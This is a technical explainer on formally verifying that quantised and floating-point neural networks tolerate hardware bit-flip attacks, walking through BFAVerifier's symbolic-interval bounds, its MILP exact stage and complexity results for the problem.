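Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit can make almost any weight in a typical network grow enormously. If such a weight has an absolute value of at least 1, the flip changes its exponent to 255, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN (not a number).

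The same thing happens on a smaller scale with 16-bit floating-point weights. Their exponent has only five bits, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. The *GPUHammer* experiments used four flippable bits on the A6000 to attack image classifiers stored in this format. Two of them fell on the top exponent bit of a weight, and in the best of 50 attempts each flip cut accuracy from about 80% to below 0.5%. The other two fell in the fraction and barely changed accuracy.

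A verifier can replace a parameter with the range of values it could take. This works well when the range is about as wide as the layer's own weights, but an exponent flip in a floating-point parameter can stretch the range to 10³⁷, which makes the bounds on the output useless. Tighter bounds wouldn't help much, because a single exponent flip can probably ruin most floating-point classifiers, so the claim of tolerance would be false.

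### Attackers for whom a one-parameter proof is informative

The newest attack papers differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. Yan and colleagues describe the conventional assumption that the attacker is an ordinary user of the same machine who knows the network's weights and training data. Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the architecture. A proof holds in either case, so the number of parameters the attack changes is what matters.

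On that measure, a proof for m = 1 is most useful for a small quantised network in memory with few flippable bits. On the least vulnerable of the 40 DDR4 modules, the memory holding 100,000 parameters would contain at most one flippable bit more than 99% of the time, if such bits are spread at random. On the same module, the memory holding a language model with 3.2 billion 8-bit parameters would contain about 2,800. The assumption therefore becomes harder to defend as networks grow, even if the memory is no more vulnerable.

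The proof also covers isolated hardware faults and attackers who can flip only one bit before the defender restores the original parameters. It gives little assurance against an attacker who can write to memory or produce flips at the rates measured in 2026. Assurance against these attackers would require a proof that covers changes to two or more parameters. Zhang and colleagues say that their method of bounding the outputs can handle several altered parameters, but their experiments alter only one.

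If a proof attempt under m = 1 fails by finding a harmful flip, that flip also disproves the claim for every larger budget, and so for all of these attackers.

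## How can many possible flips be proved harmless in one calculation?

The obvious way to check a tolerance claim is to apply every allowed attack in turn and verify each resulting network. Zhang and colleagues use this method as their baseline. For each attack vector, the baseline builds the attacked network, whose parameters are again fixed numbers, and passes it to an ordinary verifier along with the input region. If the verifier proves the property for every attacked network, the original network is tolerant.

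The baseline is sound if the verifier is sound, but it is slow. For a network with 100,000 parameters of 8 bits each and n = 4, it needs 16.2 million separate proofs for a single input region. Much of that work is repetitive, because the attacked networks come in groups of 162 that differ only in the value of one parameter.

BFAVerifier's first stage checks such a group in one calculation. It takes one parameter at a time, replaces it with an interval containing every value the attacker could give it, and computes bounds on the outputs that hold for the whole interval. A parameter treated this way is called a symbolic parameter. If the bounds rule out every wrong class, the parameter is safe whichever of the allowed bits the attacker flips. Otherwise, the program adds it to a list of unproved parameters. If the list is empty at the end, the network is tolerant. If not, a slower, exact stage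 examines the parameters on the list.

Reachability analysis computes a set that must contain every output the network could produce. The set may also include outputs the network can't produce, which can lead to a result of "unknown", so the method is only useful if its bounds are reasonably tight.

### DeepPoly's linear bounds

Both the baseline and BFAVerifier rely on DeepPoly, a 2019 method for networks with fixed parameters. DeepPoly avoids much of the imprecision of bounding each neuron separately by recording how each neuron depends on earlier ones. When a neuron subtracts two outputs that both equal an earlier value x, the difference is x − x = 0 rather than a range from −1 to 1, as in the earlier example.

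DeepPoly treats each hidden neuron as two steps, a weighted sum and a ReLU. For each step it stores a lower and an upper bound as linear expressions in earlier values, and another lower and upper bound as numbers. A weighted sum is already linear, so both of its linear bounds are the sum itself.

The ReLU step depends on the range of the sum, x, that enters it. Let l and u be the numerical bounds on x.

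- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and both bounds are x.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and so are both bounds.
- If l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU has a bend in it, and DeepPoly encloses the graph between two straight lines:

$$\lambda x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad \lambda \in \{0, 1\}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. For the lower line, DeepPoly chooses whichever value of λ leaves the smaller area between the lines. For example, if x lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75x + 0.75. The area is 6 with λ = 0 and 2 with λ = 1, so DeepPoly chooses λ = 1, which makes the lower bound x. This bound allows the ReLU's output to be as low as −1, although a ReLU never produces a negative number.

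DeepPoly bounds an output by working backwards. It replaces each neuron in the output's expression with that neuron's own lower or upper bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the network's inputs are left. It then inserts the range of each input. For a classifier, DeepPoly bounds the margin, which is the correct class's output minus another class's output. If the margin's lower bound is positive for every other class, the network chooses the correct class on the whole region.

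DeepPoly now runs on much larger networks than it did when BFAVerifier appeared. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a tool that does in advance the part of the calculation that depends only on the network's architecture. Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. On average, it was 6.57 times as fast as GPUPoly, the DeepPoly program that BFAVerifier extends.

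The program that Scepter generates for an architecture works with different weights, so the baseline could use one program for all its attacked networks, which share an architecture. But a speed-up of this size wouldn't make up for running 162 calculations per parameter.

### SymPoly: the same bounds with a symbolic parameter

SymPoly, by Zhang and colleagues, extends DeepPoly to a parameter that can take any value from $w_l$ to $w_u$. It computes bounds differently only where that parameter enters the calculation and uses DeepPoly's rules everywhere else.

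The most common case is a weight w on a connection between two neurons, where it multiplies the output of a ReLU. SymPoly inserts an extra node for the product w · ReLU(x). Let L(x) and U(x) be DeepPoly's lower and upper lines for ReLU(x). The bounds on the product then depend on the signs of the possible weights:

| Possible weights | Lower bound on w · ReLU(x) | Upper bound on w · ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
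| none negative ($w_l \ge 0$) | $w_l \cdot L(x)$ | $w_u \cdot U(x)$ |
| none positive ($w_u \le 0$) | $w_l \cdot U(x)$ | $w_u \cdot L(x)$ |
| both signs ($w_l < 0 < w_u$) | $w_l \cdot U(x)$ | $w_u \cdot U(x)$ |

If the weights have both signs, the product is lowest when the most negative weight multiplies the largest ReLU output, and highest when the most positive weight does. Neither bound uses the lower line L(x), so any knowledge that the ReLU's output is well above 0 is lost.

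These bounds treat the weight and the ReLU as a single function. Bounding the ReLU first and then multiplying the result by the interval of weights gives looser bounds whenever λ = 1. For example, suppose x is again between −1 and 3, and the weight is between 1 and 2. At x = −1, DeepPoly's lower line allows a ReLU output of −1, which is impossible. Multiplying that output by the largest weight gives −2. The best straight line below all such products is 1.25x − 0.75.

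The true product can't be negative, because neither factor is negative. SymPoly can therefore use $w_l \cdot L(x)$, which is x, as its lower bound. At x = −1 this gives −1 instead of −2. The upper bound is 1.5x + 1.5 either way, so the area between the bounds shrinks from 10 to 8.

A weight on one of the network's inputs has no ReLU before it, and the input itself may be negative. If the input x lies between $x_l$ and $x_u$ and is never negative, then w · x lies between $w_l x$ and $w_u x$. If it is never positive, the two expressions swap places. If it can have either sign, SymPoly again uses two slanted lines:

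$$\frac{w_l x_u - w_u x_l}{x_u - x_l}\,x - \eta \;\le\; w x \;\le\; \frac{w_u x_u - w_l x_l}{x_u - x_l}\,x + \eta, \qquad \eta = \frac{x_u x_l\,(w_l - w_u)}{x_u - x_l}$$

For an input x between −1 and 1 and a weight between 1 and 2, the bounds on their product are 1.5x − 0.5 and 1.5x + 0.5. They are exact at both ends of the input's range, but at x = 0, where the product must be 0, they allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. An image's grey levels are never negative, so the case of an input that can be either negative or positive does not arise in an image classifier.

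Biases are the easiest to handle because they are added to the sum and don't multiply anything. SymPoly replaces the bias with $w_l$ in the lower expression and with $w_u$ in the upper one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that all these bounds are sound, meaning that the network's outputs stay within them whichever value in the interval the parameter takes. They also turn on a GPUPoly option meant to keep the bounds sound when the computer rounds its results.

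### Running it on the four-bit network

Suppose both inputs of the four-bit network lie between 0.9 and 1, and class 1 has to win. The first hidden neuron's sum lies between −1 and −0.9, so ReLU turns it into 0. The second hidden neuron's sum, 0.3 times the first input plus 0.7 times the second, lies between 0.9 and 1, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first output is therefore always 0, and the second is the last weight times a number between 0.9 and 1.

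The last weight is −1/7, and a single flip can turn it into 1, −5/7, −3/7 or −2/7. The table compares SymPoly on three intervals with the baseline, which needs four calculations for this weight. The margin is the first output minus the second.

| Method | Last weight | Second output | Lower bound on margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | −5/7 | −0.714 to −0.643 | 0.643 | proved |
| baseline | −3/7 | −0.429 to −0.386 | 0.386 | proved |
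| baseline | −2/7 | −0.286 to −0.257 | 0.257 | proved |
| baseline | 1 | 0.9 to 1 | −1 | unknown |
| SymPoly | −5/7 to 1 | −0.714 to 1 | −1 | unknown |
| SymPoly | −5/7 to −2/7 | −0.714 to −0.257 | 0.257 | proved |
| SymPoly | 1 | 0.9 to 1 | −1 | unknown |

A single interval from −5/7 to 1 covers all four flips but proves nothing, because it mixes one harmful value with three harmless ones. After a split by sign, one calculation proves that the three negative values are harmless. Its margin of 0.257 is exactly the smallest of the three margins that the baseline finds separately. (If the interval also includes the original weight, −1/7, the margin is 0.129, which is still enough.)

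The positive part contains only the sign-bit flip, which is already known to be harmful on every input in this region. But the first stage only searches for proofs that flips are harmless, so it records "unknown" and the exact stage has to find a counterexample.

Sometimes a single interval can cover every value that a flip could give a weight. The weight from input 1 to the second hidden neuron is 0.3, and one flip can change it to −0.5, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7. For any weight between −0.5 and 0.7, the second hidden neuron's output is at least −0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.13. The margin is a seventh of that output, so it is at least about 0.019, and this one calculation proves all four flips harmless.

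The intervals must be computed from the possible bit patterns, not from the quantiser's range. For example, the weight from input 1 to the first hidden neuron is stored as −7, or 1001. Flipping its lowest bit gives 1000, which is −8, a value the quantiser never produces. The weight in use becomes −0.8, although the largest absolute weight in that layer before the attack was 0.7. An interval that stopped at −0.7 would miss this flip. With the full interval, from −0.8 to 0.1, the neuron's sum never rises above −0.17, so its output remains 0 and the flip does no harm.

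The 8 parameters that tolerate any single flip on the input (1, 1) also tolerate any single flip across this whole region. SymPoly needs 16 calculations to prove this, one for each parameter's positive interval and one for its negative interval, while the baseline needs 32.

The saving grows with the bit budget. At Q = 8 and n = 4, two intervals replace 162 separate values. A SymPoly calculation takes about as long as a DeepPoly calculation, so the number of calculations largely determines the running time. In the experiments, BFAVerifier was up to 30 times as fast as the baseline.

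### Splitting the intervals

BFAVerifier always starts by splitting a parameter's possible values by sign into two intervals. It finds the ends of each interval directly from the bits, without listing every combination of flips. For the stored integer 85 (01010101) with n = 1, flipping the sign bit gives −43, the only value in the negative interval. The positive interval runs from 21, the result of flipping the highest 1 among the other bits, to 117, the result of flipping the highest 0 among them.

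With n = 2 the intervals run from −107 to −11 and from 5 to 125. Together they cover 36 possible changes.

Splitting by sign can determine whether the proof succeeds, even when every flip is harmless. Suppose the second output of the four-bit network went through another ReLU, giving a value z, and the property required 1.02h − z to stay positive, where h is the output of the second hidden neuron. If the sign bit of the last weight flips, the weight becomes 1, z equals h, and the difference is 0.02h, which is at least 0.018. After any other single flip, z is 0 and the difference is at least 0.918, so no single flip breaks the property.

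A single calculation on the whole interval from −5/7 to 1 can't prove this. The sum that enters the new ReLU may have either sign, so DeepPoly must use its slanted upper line. The lower bound on the difference then drops to −0.024, and the result is "unknown". In each half of the interval, the sum keeps one sign and the ReLU bounds are exact, so a separate calculation for each half completes the proof.

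If an interval is still too wide, BFAVerifier uses binary search. It splits the interval at its midpoint, shrinks each half so that it begins and ends at values the attacker can reach, and tries to prove each half separately. It repeats this until it has proved every piece or failed on a piece that contains a single value. One such failure leaves the whole parameter unproved.

For the integer 85 with n = 1, the reachable positive values are 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 and 117. The midpoint of the interval from 21 to 117 is 69. If 69 goes into the lower half, the new intervals run from 21 to 69 and from 81 to 117, so the calculation no longer covers the values between 69 and 81. If the lower half fails again, the search tries 21 and 69 separately.

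Because the search can go down to single values, it proves at least every parameter that the baseline proves, but it can take longer. If all the wider intervals fail and all the single values succeed, 162 values require 322 calculations, almost twice as many as the baseline. Such cases must have been rare in the experiments, because the search added little to the running time.

### Where precision is lost

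A parameter marked "unknown" may still be safe, because the bounds can be too loose. This can happen for two reasons, and binary search helps with only one of them.

An interval contains values that no allowed flip can produce. The interval from 21 to 117 holds 97 whole numbers, but a single flip can reach only seven of them, and SymPoly also covers all the fractions in between. A network might behave correctly at all seven values and fail at 45. No calculation over the whole interval could then return "proved", because the property is false for part of it. Splitting the interval solves this by removing the gaps between reachable values.

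These gaps do no harm by themselves in the output layer. For any given input, the margin changes linearly with each weight or bias in that layer, so it is lowest at one end of the interval, and both ends are values the parameter can actually take. In earlier layers, the altered value passes through further ReLUs, so the margin can fall and then rise as the parameter increases.

The ReLU bounds also lose precision, even when every parameter is fixed. Whenever a neuron's sum can be positive or negative, the analysis replaces the ReLU's bent graph with two straight lines, and the error grows from layer to layer. A wide parameter interval makes this worse by giving more neurons sums of uncertain sign, as in the example with z. A wide input region has the same effect, and it also makes the baseline less precise. Splitting the parameter's interval does not remove the error caused by the input region.

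Zhang and colleagues argue that SymPoly's bounds are the best possible if each neuron gets only two lines and the method fixes them in advance. They suggest getting tighter bounds by splitting a difficult neuron into a case where its sum is positive and a case where it is negative, or by adjusting the slope of the lower line to suit the property instead of choosing it by area. Verifiers for fixed parameters already use both techniques, but BFAVerifier doesn't yet.

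### Other activation functions and convolutions

SymPoly's approach doesn't depend on ReLU. Some networks use the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or tanh, which has a similar S shape but runs from −1 to 1. Both curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so straight lines can enclose them as well. Let g be the sigmoid, and suppose that neither its input x nor the weight can be negative. Then

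$$w_l\,[\,g(l) + \kappa\,(x-l)\,] \;\le\; w\,g(x) \;\le\; w_u\,[\,g(u) + \kappa'\,(x-u)\,]$$

Here κ is the slope of the straight line joining the curve's points at l and u, and κ′ is the smaller of the curve's slopes at those points. Other ranges of x and negative weights lead to similar formulas. For tanh, the formulas must also allow for negative outputs, which reverse the effect of a larger weight. Zhang and colleagues give formulas only for intervals in which all weights have the same sign, and the initial split ensures that no others are needed. Their exact stage requires piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, so for sigmoid and tanh they use only the first stage, which is sound but can end in "unknown".

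Convolutional layers need no new formulas, because BFAVerifier can treat them as ordinary layers with repeated weights. But the bounds become looser, because SymPoly bounds each copy of a filter weight separately and ignores that all copies have the same value. Suppose a later neuron subtracts one product from another, where both products use the same filter weight and both inputs are 1. The result is always 0. If the weight may lie between −5/7 and −2/7, separate bounds give a range of −3/7 to 3/7, because they allow the two copies to differ. Zhang and colleagues warn that the loss of precision on convolutional networks may be significant.

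Networks that use different bit-widths in different layers are easier to handle, because the first stage only has to compute each parameter's interval from its layer's bit-width.

### Why two changed parameters are so much harder

SymPoly can bound the outputs when several parameters are symbolic at once, so a single calculation with m = 2 presents no new difficulty. The difficulty is in the number of calculations. An attacker with m = 2 may choose any two parameters, and a proof has to cover every pair. A network with K parameters has

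$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, or about 5 billion for K = 100,000. If BFAVerifier splits both intervals by sign, each pair needs four calculations. That makes 20 billion in total, compared with 200,000 for m = 1. Zhang and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which is accurate when m itself increases. For m = 2, the number of pairs grows with the square of the network's size, and that is already too fast for this approach.

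Results for m = 1 don't shorten the list, because two parameters can each be safe alone and still cause an error together. The earlier neuron, for example, tolerated a sign-bit flip in either of its weights but not in both. So a parameter that the first stage proved safe must still be checked in combination with all the others.

At the other extreme, a verifier could make every parameter symbolic at once and run a single calculation. If that succeeded, the proof would cover all pairs. But it would also have to cover an attack that changes all 100,000 parameters in the worst possible way, so almost no network could pass.

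A compromise is to make groups of parameters symbolic together, choosing the groups so that every pair of parameters appears in at least one. Groups of 100 would still require at least a million calculations for this network, and each calculation would have to allow for changes to all 100 parameters at once, although the attacker can change only two. Larger groups mean fewer calculations but looser bounds, and if the verifier can't prove a group harmless, it has to divide the group and try again. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call finding an efficient way to form such groups a significant challenge and leave it to future work.

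## How are undecided cases settled exactly, and how hard is the problem?

For attacks on one parameter, the first stage ends with a list of unproved parameters. Some are vulnerable, while others are safe but SymPoly's bounds were too loose to show it. BFAVerifier's second stage checks the whole list at once to determine whether any input in the region, combined with a flip in one of these parameters, breaks the property.

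Zhang and colleagues turn this question into a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns can be any real number and others must be whole numbers. Here the whole-number unknowns are all 0 or 1 and act as switches. Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose solver, either finds values that satisfy every constraint or shows that none exist.

An MILP can't multiply two unknowns, but the network multiplies the attacked weight by a neuron output, and both are unknown.

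### Choosing exactly one flip

For each unproved parameter $w_i$, the verifier lists all R values $w_i^1, \dots, w_i^R$ that up to n flips can produce. Each value gets a binary selection variable δ, and the parameter after the attack is

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \sum_{j=1}^{R} (w_i^j - w_i)\,\delta_i^j, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{R} \delta_i^j = 1$$

Setting $\delta_i^j$ to 1 cancels the original value and puts $w_i^j$ in its place. The second equation makes the solver switch on exactly one selection variable across the whole list, so one parameter changes and all the others keep their values. For the last weight of the four-bit network with n = 1, the first equation is

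$$\tilde w = -\tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{8}{7}\delta^1 - \tfrac{4}{7}\delta^2 - \tfrac{2}{7}\delta^3 - \tfrac{1}{7}\delta^4$$

Switching on $\delta^1$ gives 1, the result of flipping the sign bit.

The MILP requires the selection variables to add up to exactly 1, so it leaves out the attack that flips nothing. Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that the network is tolerant if and only if the MILP has no solution. But their definition of tolerance includes this attack, so the theorem also needs the network to satisfy the property before any flip. Their experiments meet this condition. Replacing "= 1" with "≤ 1" would make the condition unnecessary.

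### Multiplying a chosen weight by a neuron's output

Suppose an unproved weight w multiplies a neuron's output h. The product is

$$\tilde w h = w h + \sum_{j=1}^{R} (w^j - w)\,\delta^j h$$

The term wh is linear because w is a constant. The other terms contain δh, a product of two unknowns. But δ is either 0 or 1, so δh is either 0 or h. The MILP can therefore use a new unknown z for this product and force it to take the right value. If h always lies between L and U, four inequalities are enough:

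$$L\delta \le z \le U\delta, \qquad h - U(1-\delta) \le z \le h - L(1-\delta)$$

When δ = 0, the first pair forces z to be 0, and the second pair only repeats that h lies between L and U. When δ = 1, the second pair forces z to equal h. The encoding is therefore exact. Zhang and colleagues don't write this step out, but it is the standard way to encode the product of a binary unknown and a bounded one.

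The bounds L and U must hold in every attacked network that the MILP covers. If one of the listed weights feeds into the neuron, a flip may push h outside its range in the original network. A value of U taken from that network could then exclude a real counterexample and make the verifier unsound.

An unproved weight on one of the network's inputs works the same way, with the input in place of h. A bias doesn't multiply anything, so it needs no z.

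### Encoding ReLU exactly

For the rest of the network, Zhang and colleagues follow an existing encoding by Lomuscio and Maganti (2017). A weighted sum is already a linear equation. A ReLU needs a switch, because it behaves differently for positive and negative sums. Let x be the sum, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let y be the ReLU's output. A common way to write the ReLU uses one binary variable a:

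$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a)$$

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal x, and the first then requires x to be at least 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then requires x to be at most 0. These two cases give the two halves of the ReLU's graph. A neuron whose sum x can't change sign doesn't need the switch a.

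Solvers usually begin by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear programme that they can solve quickly. With this relaxation, the last two inequalities allow y to rise to u(x − l)/(u − l), which is DeepPoly's upper line. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. If the relaxed solution gives some switch a fractional value, such as 0.4, the solver examines two cases, one with that switch set to 0 and one with it set to 1. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each additional switch.

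The relaxed problem can already be more precise than DeepPoly because it keeps both lower bounds on y. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the property requires y − 0.5x to stay above −0.1. The true minimum is 0, at x = 0. DeepPoly uses only one lower bound, either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, and either one allows y − 0.5x to fall to −0.5, so it can't prove the property. With both bounds, the minimum is 0. No parameter varies in this example, so splitting a parameter's interval would not help. In cases like this, DeepPoly can fail to prove that a parameter is safe even after binary search has gone down to single values.

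### The input region and the broken property

The MILP describes an image region by bounding each pixel. If u is the central image, with its grey levels and the radius r rescaled so that white is 1, the constraints are

$$\max(u_i - r,\, 0) \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; \min(u_i + r,\, 1)$$

Any region that linear inequalities can describe will do, including the ranges of distance and speed in the aircraft properties.

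The output constraints describe failure, because the solver is looking for a counterexample. Let $o_i$ be the score of class i, and let g be the class that should win. Every other class gets a binary variable η, and the constraints are

$$o_i \ge o_g - M(1-\eta_i) \quad \text{for each } i \ne g, \qquad \sum_{i \ne g} \eta_i \ge 1$$

M is a constant larger than any possible difference between two scores. The inequality requires class i to score at least as high as g when $\eta_i$ = 1, and always holds when $\eta_i$ = 0. The last constraint requires at least one class to beat g. Because the lower-numbered class wins a tie, the inequality must be strict for classes numbered above g.

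(Zhang and colleagues add a second inequality for each class, which forces $\eta_i$ to 1 when class i beats g. The MILP doesn't need it. As the preprint prints it, it also forbids exact ties between g and a higher-numbered class, so it would miss an attack in which one class beats g while another ties with g.)

### What a solution means

In the four-bit network, with both inputs between 0.9 and 1 and n = 1, the first stage proves 8 of the 12 parameters safe. The other four are the two weights that lead out of the second hidden neuron and the two output biases. They have four bits each, so the MILP has 16 selection variables. It needs no ReLU switches, because neither hidden neuron's sum changes sign in this region.

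One solution sets both inputs to 0.9 and flips the lowest bit of the second output's bias. That bias changes from 0 to 1/7, and the outputs become 0 and about 0.014, so class 2 wins. On the input (1, 1), the same flip produces a tie, which class 1 wins. Six of the 16 flips break the property somewhere in the region, but only five break it on (1, 1). The solver finds the sixth because it searches over inputs and flips together.

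Every solution is a counterexample. Its input values give the image, and the selection variable that equals 1 identifies the changed parameter and its new value. Comparing the old and new bit patterns shows which bits the attacker flipped.

If there is no solution, none of the listed parameters has a harmful flip. The first stage has already proved all the others safe, so the network is tolerant. This conclusion depends on both stages being correct, because the solver never checks a parameter that the first stage wrongly marked safe.

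A single solution refutes the claim for the whole network, but it doesn't show which other listed parameters are vulnerable. Deciding that would take a separate MILP for each one.

The combined method is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. This is because an MILP has a finite number of switch settings, and each leaves a linear programme that the solver can decide. In practice, some tasks in the experiments exceeded their one-hour limit, and the guarantee is not exact because solvers round their calculations.

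### How large the programme becomes

The number of selection variables is the number of unproved parameters times the number of ways to flip each one. For 50 unproved parameters of 8 bits, this gives:

| Bit budget n | Flipped values per parameter | Selection variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 400 |
| 2 | 36 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 162 | 8,100 |

If all 50 parameters are weights, each selection variable also adds one product z and four inequalities, for a total of 32,400 inequalities at n = 4. A network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons adds at most 500 ReLU switches.

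The ReLU switches can still be harder to handle than the selection variables. Only one selection variable may equal 1, so 8,100 of them have 8,100 possible settings, while 500 independent switches have $2^{500}$. When r = 0, the input is fixed, so the chosen flip determines the state of every ReLU. Running the 8,100 attacked networks on that one image would then settle the question without a solver.

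Zhang and colleagues note that binary search in the first stage makes the MILP smaller by narrowing the range of values left for an unproved parameter. In the four-bit example, the first stage proves the last weight's three negative values harmless, so the MILP would only need to cover the value 1.

A different encoding could avoid growing with n. In two's complement, flipping a bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the verifier could use one binary variable per bit and one more per parameter to mark which parameter the attacker changes. Fifty 8-bit parameters would need 450 of these variables for any n, plus a constraint that at most n bits flip. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing such an encoding, and it wouldn't necessarily make a solver faster.

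The MILP could also cover attacks on two parameters by allowing two selection variables to equal 1, provided they belong to different parameters. Even if the two weights are in consecutive layers, each product is still a binary variable times a bounded one. However, results for single parameters can't shorten the list of candidate flips, so a network with 100,000 parameters of 8 bits would need 800,000 selection variables at n = 1.

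### Why sigmoid and tanh are different

The second stage is exact because a ReLU's graph consists of two straight pieces. Sigmoid and tanh have curved graphs, which no finite set of straight pieces can match exactly.

A verifier can enclose the curve between straight lines instead. Between x = 0 and x = 1, for example, the sigmoid lies above the line joining its end points. At x = 0.5 the line is at 0.616 and the sigmoid is at 0.622, so an MILP that uses the line as its lower bound allows outputs that are slightly too small. Using two shorter lines reduces the largest gap to about 0.0025, and adding more lines reduces it further but cannot eliminate it.

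The method remains sound because the enclosure includes every actual output, so if the MILP has no solution, no attack succeeds. But a solution may rely on a neuron output that the network can't produce. Running the attacked network would reveal this, and the verifier would then have neither a proof nor a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim completeness for these functions.

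### Which question is NP-complete?

Zhang and colleagues state that verifying tolerance is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a short proof of any "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as every other question in NP.

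The NP-complete label belongs to the question of whether a harmful attack exists, not whether the network is tolerant. The proof works by guessing an input and an attack vector, building the attacked network, running it and checking the output. An input and attack vector that produce a harmful output certify that a counterexample exists. Deciding whether the network is tolerant is the complementary problem, so it is co-NP-complete.

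Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists two results for ordinary verification of ReLU networks. Deciding whether a fixed network can reach a given set of outputs is NP-complete, and deciding whether its outputs always stay within given bounds is co-NP-complete.

One run of the network is enough to confirm a verifier's counterexample, but a finding that the network is tolerant is probably harder to check. If every tolerant network had a short proof that was quick to check, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

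An input consists of real numbers and might have infinitely many digits, so the membership proof needs a certificate other than the input itself. Wurm describes the usual one, which records which ReLUs are active and which output constraint fails. With those choices fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear programme can find a suitable input in polynomial time.

To show that the problem is as hard as ordinary verification, Zhang and colleagues build a larger network from several separate copies of a given one. All the copies receive the same input, and the new property requires at least one of them to behave correctly. An attack that changes one parameter can disturb only one copy, so if the original network always behaves correctly, an undisturbed copy still does. If the original fails on some input, all the copies fail on it without any flip. The large network is therefore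 tolerant exactly when the original satisfies its property. (The proof uses n + 1 copies. The argument actually needs m + 1, but with m = 1 and n at least 1 there are enough either way.)

Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the inputs rather than the flips. For m = 1 and a fixed bit-width, the number of attacks grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and checking each attack is one ordinary verification problem. If there is also only a single input, trying every attack takes polynomial time. The first stage also takes polynomial time when m = 1, but only because it sometimes returns "unknown".

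NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so many real networks may be easier to verify. But the hardness doesn't seem to depend on finely tuned weights. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian, who adds independent random noise to every weight and bias before verification. Even then, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

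### When parameters vary continuously

A flipped bit can give a parameter only finitely many values, but other faults can change parameters by arbitrary amounts. In analogue hardware, for example, every weight may deviate slightly from its intended value. Wurm models this by letting each parameter vary independently within its own interval, and asks whether some choice of parameters and input produces an unsafe output.

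He proves that this question is complete for the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ. This class contains the questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and is probably larger.

The result holds even if every node outputs its weighted sum, with no ReLU or other activation function. With fixed parameters, such a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and a linear programme is enough to settle any of the usual verification questions about it. When the parameters can vary, an uncertain weight multiplies a value that depends on other uncertain weights, so the equations are no longer linear.

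A small case of Wurm's construction shows how this happens. The input is fixed at 1, and there are two uncertain weights, a and q. Weight a leads from the input to a node, whose value is then a. Weight q appears on two connections, one from that node, which produces qa, and one from the input, which produces q. The network outputs a, q and qa. Let the output be unsafe if q = a + 1 and qa = 1. An unsafe output then requires a(a + 1) = 1, whose only positive solution is

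$$a = \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.618$$

If weight a can take any value between 0.5 and 0.7, and weight q any value between 1.5 and 1.7, exactly one combination of weights is unsafe. Linking many such equations lets a network encode a hard system of polynomial equations, even though its input is fixed.

Wurm shows that the problem remains this hard under four restrictions:

- Each uncertain parameter has its own interval.
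- No parameter appears on more than two connections.
- The intervals may be very narrow. With P parameters, their half-widths need not exceed $1/P^c$, for any constant c fixed in advance. For 1,000 parameters and c = 2, that is one millionth.
- Linear equations between the outputs define the unsafe set.

The second restriction still lets a parameter appear twice, which the construction requires. In the example, q must be both a multiplier and an output so that the unsafe condition can compare it with a. Convolutional layers also use the same parameter on several connections. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when each parameter appears on only one connection and varies independently.

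The same results hold for ReLU networks. Wurm also shows that, for these networks, the defender's question of whether every choice of parameters and input is safe is complete for ∀ℝ, the complement of ∃ℝ. This is true even when "safe" only means that one output stays above a threshold.

Wurm's paper is a preprint dated 25 September 2026. He says that he used a language model to draft arguments and that he checked every proof himself. The central construction is short enough for readers to check by hand.

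### Why a finite list of flips avoids this

Wurm warns developers against extending an MILP verifier by simply treating the parameters as unknowns. The constraints would then contain products of unknowns, and no reformulation could in general turn them into an MILP of polynomial size unless ∃ℝ equals NP. BFAVerifier's second stage resembles this extension but avoids the problem by restricting each parameter to a finite list of values.

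The search for a harmful attack stays in NP, even if the attacker may change many parameters. Once the flipped bits are fixed, all the weights are constants, which leaves an ordinary verification problem whose counterexamples have short certificates. Adding the flipped bits to the certificate keeps it short. This conclusion is an inference from Wurm's analysis and the proof by Zhang and colleagues; Wurm doesn't draw it himself. The closest result in his paper concerns repairing a network by changing some of its parameters. He places that problem in a lower complexity class if the new values come from a finite grid than if they may vary continuously.

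His abstract nevertheless names bit-flip attacks as an example of the fault model behind the ∃ℝ result, which is misleading for stored integers. In the example above, the only unsafe value of a is irrational. A stored weight is an integer times a rational step size, so no pattern of flipped bits could produce that value. A harmful fault therefore exists in the continuous version of the question but not in the bit-flip version.

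SymPoly can treat a parameter as continuous because it needs only bounds that are valid over the interval and may return "unknown". The exact stage has to work with the individual values.

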